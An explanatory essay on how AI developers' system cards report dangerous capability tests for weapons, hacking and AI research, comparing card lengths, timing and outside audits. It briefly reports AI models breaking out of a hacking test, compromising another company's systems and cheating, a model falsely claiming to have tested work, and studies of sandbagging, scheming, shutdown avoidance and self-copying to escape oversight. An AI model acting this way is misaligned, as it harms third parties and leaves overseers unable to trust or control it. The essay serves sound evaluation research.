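# How frontier AI system cards report dangerous capability evaluations, 2023 to 2026

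## What is a system card, and what does it report about dangerous capabilities?

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, what risks it carries and how it was tested for safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) regularly publish one with a new release, though some call it a model card or a model report. Since 2023, developers have used these documents to report whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or could take over the work of AI researchers. Companies cite those results when they argue that a model is safe enough to release, so it matters whether outsiders can tell what the results mean.

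### Where system cards came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) responded to concerns about bias by proposing that anyone who releases a trained machine learning model should attach a record of one to two pages. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and buyers of such systems had no way to predict such failures. A model card would state the model's intended uses, the data its makers had tested it on, and how well it worked for different groups of people. It would also name the developer, partly so that readers could spot a conflict of interest, which remains a concern because the company that builds the model still writes the card.

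Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) shifted the focus from describing a single model to describing a whole product, in which several models work alongside other software and human staff. Meta's pilot explained how Instagram ranks posts in a feed. OpenAI adopted the term at about the same time. In April 2022 it published an account of the risks of its image generator DALL·E 2, in a file named "system-card" according to the link in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

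The GPT-4 card, which OpenAI published in March 2023 inside the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), covered weapons, hacking and autonomy alongside more familiar problems such as bias and invented facts. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. Testers put the same weapons questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes cut several hours from the research without losing accuracy. They also found that it could explain some software flaws but did poorly at building attacks that exploit them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire money and avoid shutdown, and judged it ineffective at this. OpenAI reported nearly all of these findings in prose. In the passage on weapons, it did not give test scores, the number of questions, or what finding would have delayed the release.

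### What counts as a dangerous capability evaluation

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and nine other institutions, describes these evaluations alongside alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities for harm. A model can easily be dangerous without being misaligned, for example if it obediently helps a malicious user. Dangerous capabilities and misalignment can also occur together, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated hacking test and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

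Developers have settled on three main domains of dangerous capability. ChemBio covers chemical and biological weapons. Cyber covers finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AI research covers whether a model can do the work of the people who build models. The harm from this is less direct, but Barnett and Thiergart (2024) worry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that AI systems that automate AI research could advance AI capabilities faster than human evaluators can follow. Some cards also cover other areas, such as persuasion or whether a model could copy its own files to a new server. The review *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts this copying ability as dangerous because a misaligned system could use it to escape human oversight.

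*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, classifies a skill as dangerous, rather than just impressive, when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". What meets this standard depends on the domain. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a test can closely resemble a real attack. Someone who wants to release a pathogen also needs materials, a laboratory and hands-on skill, and a model supplies none of these.

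### Why developers publish the results

Developers publish these results mostly because they have promised to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous capability tests, lists the commitments that rely on such tests: the voluntary promises companies made to the White House in 2023, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the companies' own safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how much dangerous capability it will tolerate in a model before it adds stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework commits the company to publishing the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk category it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model.

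When a developer adopts a safety framework, its system cards can also report risk ratings and the rules that follow from them. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI tested for risks in cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tried several methods to bring out the model's abilities and passed the results to its internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommended a rating of borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other three categories. Under OpenAI's rules the highest category rating set the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium. If the rating had been high, OpenAI's rules would have delayed release until safeguards lowered it. The GPT-4 card of March 2023 had no such ratings or rules.

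### From a test to a safety claim

Take an invented line of the sort that a card might contain: "The model scored 62% on a virology test." Before it means anything, a reader needs to know

- what misuse the test bears on, and by whom;
- how many questions it had, in what form, and who wrote and marked the answers;
- which version of the model sat the test, with which safeguards switched on, and how hard the testers worked to get its best performance;
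- whether 62% is a single run, an average or the best of several, and how far it could move by chance;
- what people scored on the same questions, and which people;
- what score the developer had decided, before the test, would be worrying;
- what the developer concluded, and what other evidence it relied on.

These facts follow the order of the reasoning, which starts from a threat model, a statement of who might cause what harm and by what route. McCaslin and colleagues give an example: a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens, and its main barrier is specialised laboratory technique. For that threat, a test on troubleshooting failed experiments is much more relevant than a test of textbook facts. Without the threat model, a reader cannot tell whether a result of 62% is worrying, since the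 same help might matter a great deal to a novice and hardly at all to a state laboratory. It is also hard to compare companies without one. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common testing framework, argues that developers' results are too specific to each company, or too disconnected from one another, to add up to one profile.

Many ChemBio tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A model that guesses blindly gets about 25% on a multiple-choice benchmark with four options but close to nothing on open questions, so a score of 62% reflects a different level of performance on each format. McCaslin and colleagues add that scores on the two formats may correlate poorly, and that answer keys contain errors. A sample question, with the sensitive parts blacked out, often shows the difficulty faster than any description.

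Elicitation is the effort that testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. It includes the choice of which version to test. Developers train their released models to refuse requests about weapons, so a released model may score badly because it declined to answer. For this reason, OpenAI examined both an early GPT-4 with minimal safeguards and the launch version, and some developers test a "helpful-only" model, which they have trained not to refuse. If a system card doesn't identify the version tested, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a lack of knowledge or refusals to answer.

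Readers need the sample size to interpret the score. If the virology test had 50 questions, 62% means 31 right answers, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval (the range that allows for chance in which questions came up) of about 49% to 75%. With 1,000 questions, the interval would be 59% to 65%. A card could also give "62%" as either the average of ten runs or the best of the ten, which are different measures.

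A baseline is what a model's score is compared with, usually the performance of human experts, novices or an earlier model on the same test. A model that scores 62% on a virology test has outperformed virologists if they average 40%, but not if they average 90%. OpenAI's GPT-4 testers used search engines as their baseline, which helps show what a model adds to the tools people already have. A more demanding way to measure this is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't.

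Thresholds cause most of the difficulty, because the word covers two things. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards, and developers state it in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's definitions, in which "High" means abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means abilities that bring a meaningful risk of an unprecedented new route. Tests don't produce results in those terms, so a developer also needs a second kind of threshold, a rule that connects scores to the policy.

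McCaslin and colleagues show what such a rule could look like. In their example, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. This is a rule-out, an argument that a test result places the model below the threshold. A score of 60% or more counts only as minor evidence that the model has the ability, and calls for further tests. The rule gives more weight to a low score because the test is probably easier than real laboratory work, so failing it is more informative than passing it. Under this rule, our invented model's score of 62% does not show that the model is dangerous, but it no longer supports a rule-out. On a 50-question test, two fewer right answers would have supported one. The developer must also have set the 60% cutoff before it saw the result, or readers cannot exclude the possibility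 that it chose the cutoff to suit the score.

The conclusion comes last and gives the developer's judgement of the model's risk, based on all the evidence together. If the reasoning is missing, readers must guess how the developer got from the scores to the conclusion. The reasoning matters more because insiders make the judgement. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group that recommended GPT-4o's rating also approves the company's threat models.

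### Why a score is a lower bound

Even if a card supplies everything on the list, the 62% is only a lower bound on the model's ability, because a model may fail a task it can do if the testers went about it badly. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for discovering and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software around a model that provides tools and lets it act in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original 5% therefore understated by a factor of twenty what an attacker could do with GPT-4 Turbo.

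Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on ability. This seems logically right, but a decision about misuse doesn't require an upper bound. Testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers will. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, because a developer can test versions without safety training and can train a model specifically for the dangerous task. Attackers can do neither unless they obtain the model's files. But Barnett and Thiergart think current testing falls well short. A rule-out is only as strong as the elicitation behind it, so a reader who learns nothing about the elicitation cannot judge the rule-out.

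A score sets a floor only if the model earned it, because lucky guesses or a leaked answer key can inflate a result. In the July 2026 incident, according to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test they were taking. Even when the score is earned, the floor is for test performance, which is not the same as harm. CSIS compares two biology studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI help made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-step work.

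### Good reporting and good testing

McCaslin and colleagues' standard grades only how developers report their tests, not the quality of the tests. A system card can meet every criterion even if its tests are badly flawed, provided that an outsider could discover the flaws from the card. For this reason, they warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe.

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI reported candidly on a weak test. It disclosed that ARC had been unable to train the model further for its tasks and had never had the released version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI added that a reliable judgement would require ARC to do that training and test the released version. Readers of the card could therefore see that the test showed little about the released GPT-4.

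For its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That probably made it a better test. But McCaslin and colleagues mention this change when they criticize developers for altering published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. Readers who can't follow the changes can't compare the new score with published ones or try to reproduce it.

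## How much do developers publish, and how has it grown since 2023?

Developers publish far more about their models than they did in 2023. But some publish many times as much as others, and most of the added pages are not about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model released with and without extra safeguards. It has 317 pages, 16 of them on ChemBio tests. The GPT-4 card gave no ChemBio scores.

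### Page and word counts

The table gives the length of eight cards and the number of pages in each on ChemBio, cyber and AI research. Lengths marked "at least" come from a comparison of eight companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The institute cited the pages on which each company reports its tests, and a card may continue past the last page cited.

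| Model and developer | Date of card | Length | Pages on ChemBio, cyber and AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | at least 43 pages | 21 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 20 August 2025 | at least 6 pages | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 | at least 20 pages | 8, and 7 in a separate technical report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | at least 148 pages | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 212 pages | – |
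| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 317 pages | 45 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12 August 2026 | about 40 pages | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | about 28,000 words | – |

The figures for Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 come from the cards' contents lists. The 212-page figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, a post on a small blog (ypyl, 2026). OpenAI published the Astra card as a web page without page numbers, so only a word count is available.

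A card's length depends more on which company wrote it than on when it came out. The *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, came out two months after the Fable 5 card and is about an eighth as long. Each company's cards have still grown. xAI's coverage of cyber and ChemBio tests grew from two pages for Grok 4 to six for Grok 4.6, and Anthropic's cards grew from roughly 150 pages to more than 300 in under nine months.

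Page counts for the same card can differ slightly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews nearly every major system card at length, gives the Fable 5 card 319 pages in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, but the card's last printed page number is 317. Word counts can differ by more.

The largest word count comes from *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems. The article covers 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words, or about 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. It also puts the average system card at about 30,700 words. The two figures are inconsistent if both cover all 22 cards, because 476,000 words over 22 cards is about 21,600 each.

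The most likely explanation is that the average covers only the documents that developers call system cards. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name, while xAI publishes model cards and Meta publishes reports. Campsie and colleagues don't say how many documents they averaged, but it can't be more than 15, since 16 cards averaging 30,700 words would exceed the total. If it were 12, for example, the other ten documents would average about 10,800 words. If this explanation is right, 30,700 words is a fair figure for a card from OpenAI or Anthropic but much too high for other developers' documents.

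The average is probably too high for OpenAI as well. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the website that accompanies the article, lists the Astra card at 28,000 words, and Campsie and colleagues identify it as the longest OpenAI card in their collection. If OpenAI's longest card is below the average, Anthropic's cards must be pulling the average up.

The number of cards has also risen. The website now lists 28 entries, 24 of them from 2026. The list is incomplete, since it omits Claude Opus 4.6 and everything Anthropic published before April 2026, but it includes seven Claude models from between April and September 2026. Following what a single developer reports now means reading a very long document almost every month.

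### What the pages are about

Dangerous capabilities take up only 45 of the 317 pages in the Fable 5 card, or 14%: 16 on ChemBio, 17 on AI research and 12 on cyber. Anthropic gave 119 pages to its alignment assessment, which covers, among other things, whether the model misleads users or takes reckless actions. Ordinary benchmarks, in fields such as coding, finance and law, fill 56 pages. Another 34 cover model welfare, or whether the model might have interests that matter.

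The count of 45 pages is generous. Four of the cyber pages report attempts to break the model's safeguards and don't measure its hacking ability. Eight of the AI research pages are anecdotes from Anthropic's own use of the model, such as one in which Claude claimed to have tested some work end to end when it had not. These anecdotes bear on the risk judgement because Anthropic uses them to argue that the model falls short of its human researchers. Leaving out these twelve pages reduces the count to 33, about a tenth of the card.

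Some of the alignment pages, however, matter for the capability tests. In six of them, Anthropic examines whether the model might deliberately underperform on dangerous capability evaluations. That possibility is a reason to doubt the scores in the earlier sections.

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 card has 38 pages on the same three domains, going by the institute's citations. If the last page cited is also the card's last page, Anthropic more than doubled the length of its cards between September 2025 and June 2026 but added only seven pages on dangerous capabilities. The institute may have drawn the boundaries of each topic a little differently, but that wouldn't explain a gap this wide. Nearly all the growth was in other subjects, especially alignment.

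OpenAI's cards are shorter, but at least one gives a larger share of its pages to dangerous capabilities. The GPT-5 card covers them on pages 23 to 43, which is 21 of at least 43 pages, or at most half. In the Sonnet 4.5 card the share is at most a quarter, and the GPT-5 card would have to be more than 80 pages long for its share to be that low. The two cards therefore differ less in how many pages they devote to weapons, hacking and AI research than their total lengths suggest, though the Sonnet 4.5 card's 38 pages are still nearly twice the GPT-5 card's 21.

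Page shares can mislead as much as page totals. The Grok 4.6 card spends six of its 40 or so pages on cyber and ChemBio, about 15%, against 9% for the same two domains in the Fable 5 card. Yet xAI covers seven ChemBio benchmarks in three pages, less than half a page each. The three remaining pages in the table are under the heading "R&D enablement", where xAI presents the model's skill at AI research as a selling point, while Anthropic treats the same kind of skill as a risk. xAI writes in the introduction that the card's main purpose is to detail what the model can do and where it is most useful.

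### Length and detail

Pages per test may be a better rough measure of detail. The ChemBio section of the Sonnet 4.5 card covers six kinds of test in twelve pages. OpenAI covered six kinds in five pages for GPT-5, and xAI covered four benchmarks on one page for Grok 4. The institute also recorded more about methods for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, noting how the testers set up the model, what human experts scored, and the numerical results. For Grok 4's ChemBio tests, it noted only benchmarks and scores.

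This measure has limits, because a page of description can be padding and a single table can be informative. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5: The System Card* (2026), called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 stingy after reading Anthropic's, and thought that its tests might well miss a new dangerous capability. But he could still report from the card that the model scored 50% on TroubleshootingBench, a test of laboratory problem-solving, while its predecessor and the expert baseline were both at 36%. Those three numbers are more informative than several pages of prose without them. He could also see that OpenAI had not shown how much the more powerful Pro version had improved, because the charts compared GPT-5.5 Pro with the ordinary version of GPT-5.4.

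His complaint about thinness seems to be mostly about the range of topics covered. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card* he again found the OpenAI card a light read that left out many things Anthropic covers. For dangerous capabilities, a narrow range matters if it means nobody tested for a plausible route to harm, but much less if the missing material is about welfare or office work.

OpenAI's cards also became more informative in a way that added little to their length. In the preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted performance against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem, where it would once have given a single score. Such a curve takes up about as much room as a bar chart, and it shows whether performance was still improving at the highest effort tested.

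Longer cards also have a drawback, because people read long documents selectively. Mowshowitz, who probably reads these cards more closely than anyone else outside the companies, wrote that he would gloss over whatever had changed little since Anthropic's previous ones. Campsie and colleagues list length first among the reasons models are hard to compare. They add that developers often run different tests, or run the same test with different versions, tools or settings.

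### Evidence in other documents

Developers usually publish more about a model than its system card. Anthropic also issues periodic Risk Reports on its models, and it wrote parts of the Fable 5 card as amendments to the latest one. In both the ChemBio and AI research sections, it describes how the new findings change that report's analysis, so a reader needs the report to know what the analysis was. Anthropic also added new filters to Fable 5 that detect questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it explained why in a separate launch blog post.

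In the card for its next release, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again refers readers to another document, its August 2026 Risk Report, to learn why recent incidents in cyber evaluations had made it less certain. The public version of that report is redacted, so readers can't see all of the reasoning.

Google split the evidence on Gemini 2.5 Pro between a model card and a technical report. The institute had to cite both for the cyber tests (pages 14–17 of the card and 30–32 of the report) and for AI research (pages 17–19 and 33–36). The card gave no methods for the tests of whether the model could deceive its overseers, so the institute found them in a research paper by Phuong and colleagues (2025). The card alone has eight pages on ChemBio, cyber and AI research. Adding the technical report gives 15, which may be too many if the two documents overlap.

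Meta publishes separate reports for different versions of its Muse Spark model. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers the original model. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and Meta concluded that this mode left the model's risk thresholds unchanged. In a third report, dated 9 July 2026, Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached its "high risk" threshold before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 followed in August and September. Someone who knows only the report on the original model could easily have the wrong risk level for the version in use.

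OpenAI tends to publish updates. For GPT-5.6, it issued a preview card, then OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, and a further document on changes to the model in August. For GPT-6 Astra, it instead added later products to the existing card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and another a week later on "dots", a line of agents powered by Astra. A count of cards would miss Sol and Luna because neither appendix is a separate card.

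Splitting the evidence across documents makes sense because test results change with each release, while the argument about what a dangerous biological capability would look like changes slowly and applies to every model a company makes. Repeating that argument in each card would be wasteful. But readers then have to piece together documents published on different dates. Counting only the card's pages understates how much Anthropic and Google publish, and adding up all the documents counts any overlapping material more than once.

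### Cards that change after publication

Developers also revise cards after publication, so citations of the same card can refer to different texts. Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on 11 and 25 June 2026. The second revision changed the misalignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. The two had differed for 16 days.

xAI corrected several results in the Grok 4.6 card five days after release, including those for HackerBench, one of its four cyber tests. OpenAI's revisions to the Astra card mostly concern other topics. It corrected health scores that a faulty test setup had distorted, and removed a chart from the section on whether the model reasons about how testers will grade it.

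All three companies list their changes at the front of the card, which is much better than changing the text silently. But these lists often show that a number changed without giving the earlier value. Anyone comparing cards over time should note the date of the version they used.

Scores for older models can also change between cards. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. Comparing scores within one card is therefore the safest way to measure improvement, because comparing scores from different cards mixes real progress with changes in the test and in the older model.

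### Cards that came late

The clearest case of a late card is Grok 4. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote on 17 July 2025 that xAI had released the model without a system card, despite Musk's warnings about the dangers of AI. xAI later published a card dated 20 August, so people had been using Grok 4 for at least 34 days before they could read any test results in a card. The card was brief, naming four ChemBio benchmarks and two cyber benchmarks. According to the institute, it did not place the model in any risk category.

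Meta's delay with Muse Spark was shorter. Fortune (2026) reported the launch on 8 April 2026, along with Meta's statement that the model had gone through extensive evaluation before deployment. Meta dated the Safety & Preparedness Report 28 April, so for 20 days the public had the company's summary of the evaluation without the report. Meta had earlier described these reports as a way to explain its deployment decisions and had promised to include where its evaluations fell short.

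A developer can run its tests on time and still publish the card late. Meta says it ran its evaluations before release, and the dates are consistent with this. Delay matters because it prevents outsiders from checking the developer's case for release soon after the decision. If a card published a month after launch contains a weak argument, the model is already in wide use, and withdrawing it costs the company far more than postponing the release would have.

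OpenAI, by contrast, published the preview card for GPT-5.6 before general release, and Mowshowitz treated that card as the best available hint about the model while he waited for the model itself. This gave outsiders time to raise objections before everyone had access. Publishing early also meant the first card couldn't be final, and OpenAI said in it that an updated version would follow at general release. That drawback seems acceptable as long as readers can tell the two versions apart.

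xAI has since closed most of the gap in timing. It published a card for Grok 4.5, and its card for Grok 4.6 has the same date as the release. Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with any kind of extensive documentation. Since both Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 had cards, the claim must turn on the word "extensive".

### Developers that report little or nothing

The institute's comparison found no mention of cyber or AI research tests for three of the eight models it covered: DeepSeek's R1, GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It also described no biology or chemistry tests for them, noting in that area only that Z.ai had run its final round of safety evaluations on the released version of GLM-4.6.

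Meta disclosed little more about Llama 4 than about Muse Spark, the generation that followed it. It said experts had helped design evaluations of whether Llama 4 could help attackers with chemical or biological weapons, but did not say what the evaluations covered or how they worked. The institute found tests related to AI research in documents from only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

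Reporting has spread since then. Free Systems now has entries for the Chinese models DeepSeek V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and for two models from the French company Mistral. It has none for Alibaba or Z.ai. An entry doesn't necessarily mean that the developer tested for dangerous capabilities, because some of the cards in the collection deal mostly with ordinary benchmarks.

If a developer publishes no test results, outsiders can't tell whether it tested the model privately or not at all. Whether a developer ran tests matters more for companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, which let anyone download models like R1 and GLM-4.6, because they can't recall the copies if someone later finds a dangerous ability.

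## How have outsiders measured the quality of reporting?

Several groups have scored system cards, or the companies that write them, against lists of criteria rather than relying on page counts, which are a poor measure of quality. Their verdicts seem to conflict. One group reported a sharp fall in transparency between 2024 and 2025, while another had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the groups counted.

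### The STREAM audit of three cards

The most detailed study of dangerous capability reporting is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025), which compares three cards with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three researchers helped write. The cards are OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. STREAM came out in August, so no developer had written its card with the standard in mind.

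In the audit, graders scored each ChemBio benchmark in a card separately, marking each applicable criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. STREAM's rubric splits every criterion into a minimum and some further elements. A card earned partial credit for supplying the whole minimum, and full credit for also supplying all or most of the further elements. If a developer said it had withheld a detail because it was sensitive, the graders still gave credit if an outside body had attested to the detail.

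Two of the three authors graded most benchmarks independently, noting the passages they relied on and writing a short reason for each judgement. All three then reviewed the results together, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. Before finalising the grades, they sent each company's safety team a summary with the reasons and invited objections. Because time was short, only one analyst did the first reading of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, which received the lowest marks.

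For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card earned at least partial credit, and for 8 of those, at least one card earned full credit. No card earned any credit on the other 7, which include giving an example question and describing the elicitation in full.

STREAM itself has 28 criteria. Reed and colleagues don't explain why they counted 23, but the number follows from their checklist if alternatives count only once:

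- three criteria apply when people grade the answers, and three others when a model does;
- three apply when the developer used a human baseline, and two others when it did not.

A single test normally needs one set from each pair, so at most 23 criteria apply to it. Fewer apply to some tests. For example, a multiple-choice test needs no grader, which removes three criteria, and the lack of a human baseline removes one more. This leaves 19, the total used for the virology test in the Gemini card.

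The figure of 16 overstates how well any single card reported its tests, because it combines the best result for each criterion from any test in the three cards. Counting criteria met at least partly, the best-documented test in the Claude Opus 4 card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card met 5 of 19. On the same basis, Reed and colleagues give o3 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

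The paper describes the gap between the composite and the real cards as partly encouraging, since each developer could improve a lot by copying the others. For example, all three cards reported some version of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without confidence intervals. Adding a published human score to a table takes a developer almost no effort.

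The audit probably overstates the quality of the industry's reporting. Reed and colleagues chose comparatively detailed cards and left out companies whose cards had too little on ChemBio to compare. But they graded only benchmarks, so cards got no credit for uplift trials or expert red-teaming (open-ended attempts to get harmful help out of a model). They accept that reasonable people using the same rubric could grade some criteria differently.

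### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on how responsibly they develop AI. The panel includes the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. They worked from 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from whistleblower protection to military use. Only the Risk Assessment domain deals mainly with dangerous capability testing. It has six indicators:

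- whether the company runs dangerous capability evaluations;
- how clearly it explains its elicitation;
- whether it runs uplift trials;
- whether outsiders review its evaluations;
- whether outsiders test the model before release;
- whether it pays people who find safety flaws.

The institute's staff gathered the evidence from public documents up to 3 June 2026 and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Panel members then gave each company one letter grade per domain, though not every member graded every domain. They could weight the indicators as they liked and did not have to agree, because the institute averaged their grades.

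In Risk Assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Two panellists thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, and another praised Anthropic's tests of AI research ability and of scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own aims. One panellist complained that the companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test for.

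Another panellist found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including a lack of data on AI research. The panel was grading the Grok 4.1 card. The later Grok 4.6 card covers AI research, though only as a selling point, so part of that criticism may be out of date.

These grades reflect both what companies report and what they do. A developer that plainly states it ran no uplift trial can still lose marks, even though its reporting on that point is complete. None of the nine companies reported an uplift trial for the model that the panel graded. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

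The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether an average of C+ reflects broad agreement or a mixture of As and Ds. Small differences in score can also change the letter grade. The institute's table lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C, but the accompanying text lists it as a C+. The table is probably right, because OpenAI scored 2.28, a C+ requires 2.3, and the institute seems to have rounded every score down. A rise of 0.12 in one of the six domains would have lifted OpenAI to a C+.

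### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run an annual index with an even broader scope. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as training data and energy, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and the effects of that use.

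Two members of the team independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and discussed the other 138 until they reached consensus. The companies then had a week to give a first response, and many followed up with emails and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points.

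The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. Anthropic's score is 46 in one passage of the paper and 43 in another.

The team had rewritten most of the indicators since 2024. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team made several indicators stricter so that companies would earn points only for useful information. Before, a company could earn a point for saying that its language model could do "text generation". Now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

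Some of the changes made points easier to earn. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind. They can also earn a point for information they don't have if they say so and name the supplier that has it.

The findings on evaluation methods are more relevant to system cards than the average score is. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may have already seen the answers.

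Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM published enough for outsiders to reproduce its results. But Wan and colleagues use "risks" broadly, to include ordinary failings such as bias. A company can easily publish the prompts for a bias test, but publishing those for a bioweapons test could help someone make a weapon, so IBM's result is a poor guide to what is feasible for chemical and biological risks.

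No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet, and the project's website presents the paper of December 2025 as the current one.

### An early table, and ratings of frameworks

In an earlier comparison, from 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, tabulated how the companies tested for dangerous capabilities. He compared which threats they covered, how well they shared their methods and results, and how much access they gave outside testers before release. He ranked Google DeepMind first, with OpenAI and Anthropic close behind, Meta far behind them, and everyone else further back, and he wrote that xAI and Amazon seemed to be doing nothing.

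He was the only judge and said he endorsed the ranking only weakly. He also left out the quality of the tests, because he had not worked out which ones were good, and he warned that this might matter more than everything in the table. That seems right, because a company that ran and documented a dozen weak tests would look better in such a table than a company with a single excellent test.

The table predates every card in the STREAM audit, so it is now mostly of historical interest. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman had last updated his website in September 2025.

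SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rates companies' safety frameworks, not their system cards. It looks at how each framework provides for identifying risks, setting thresholds, planning safeguards and assigning responsibility. The institute used SaferAI's indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain of its index, but its own panel did the grading.

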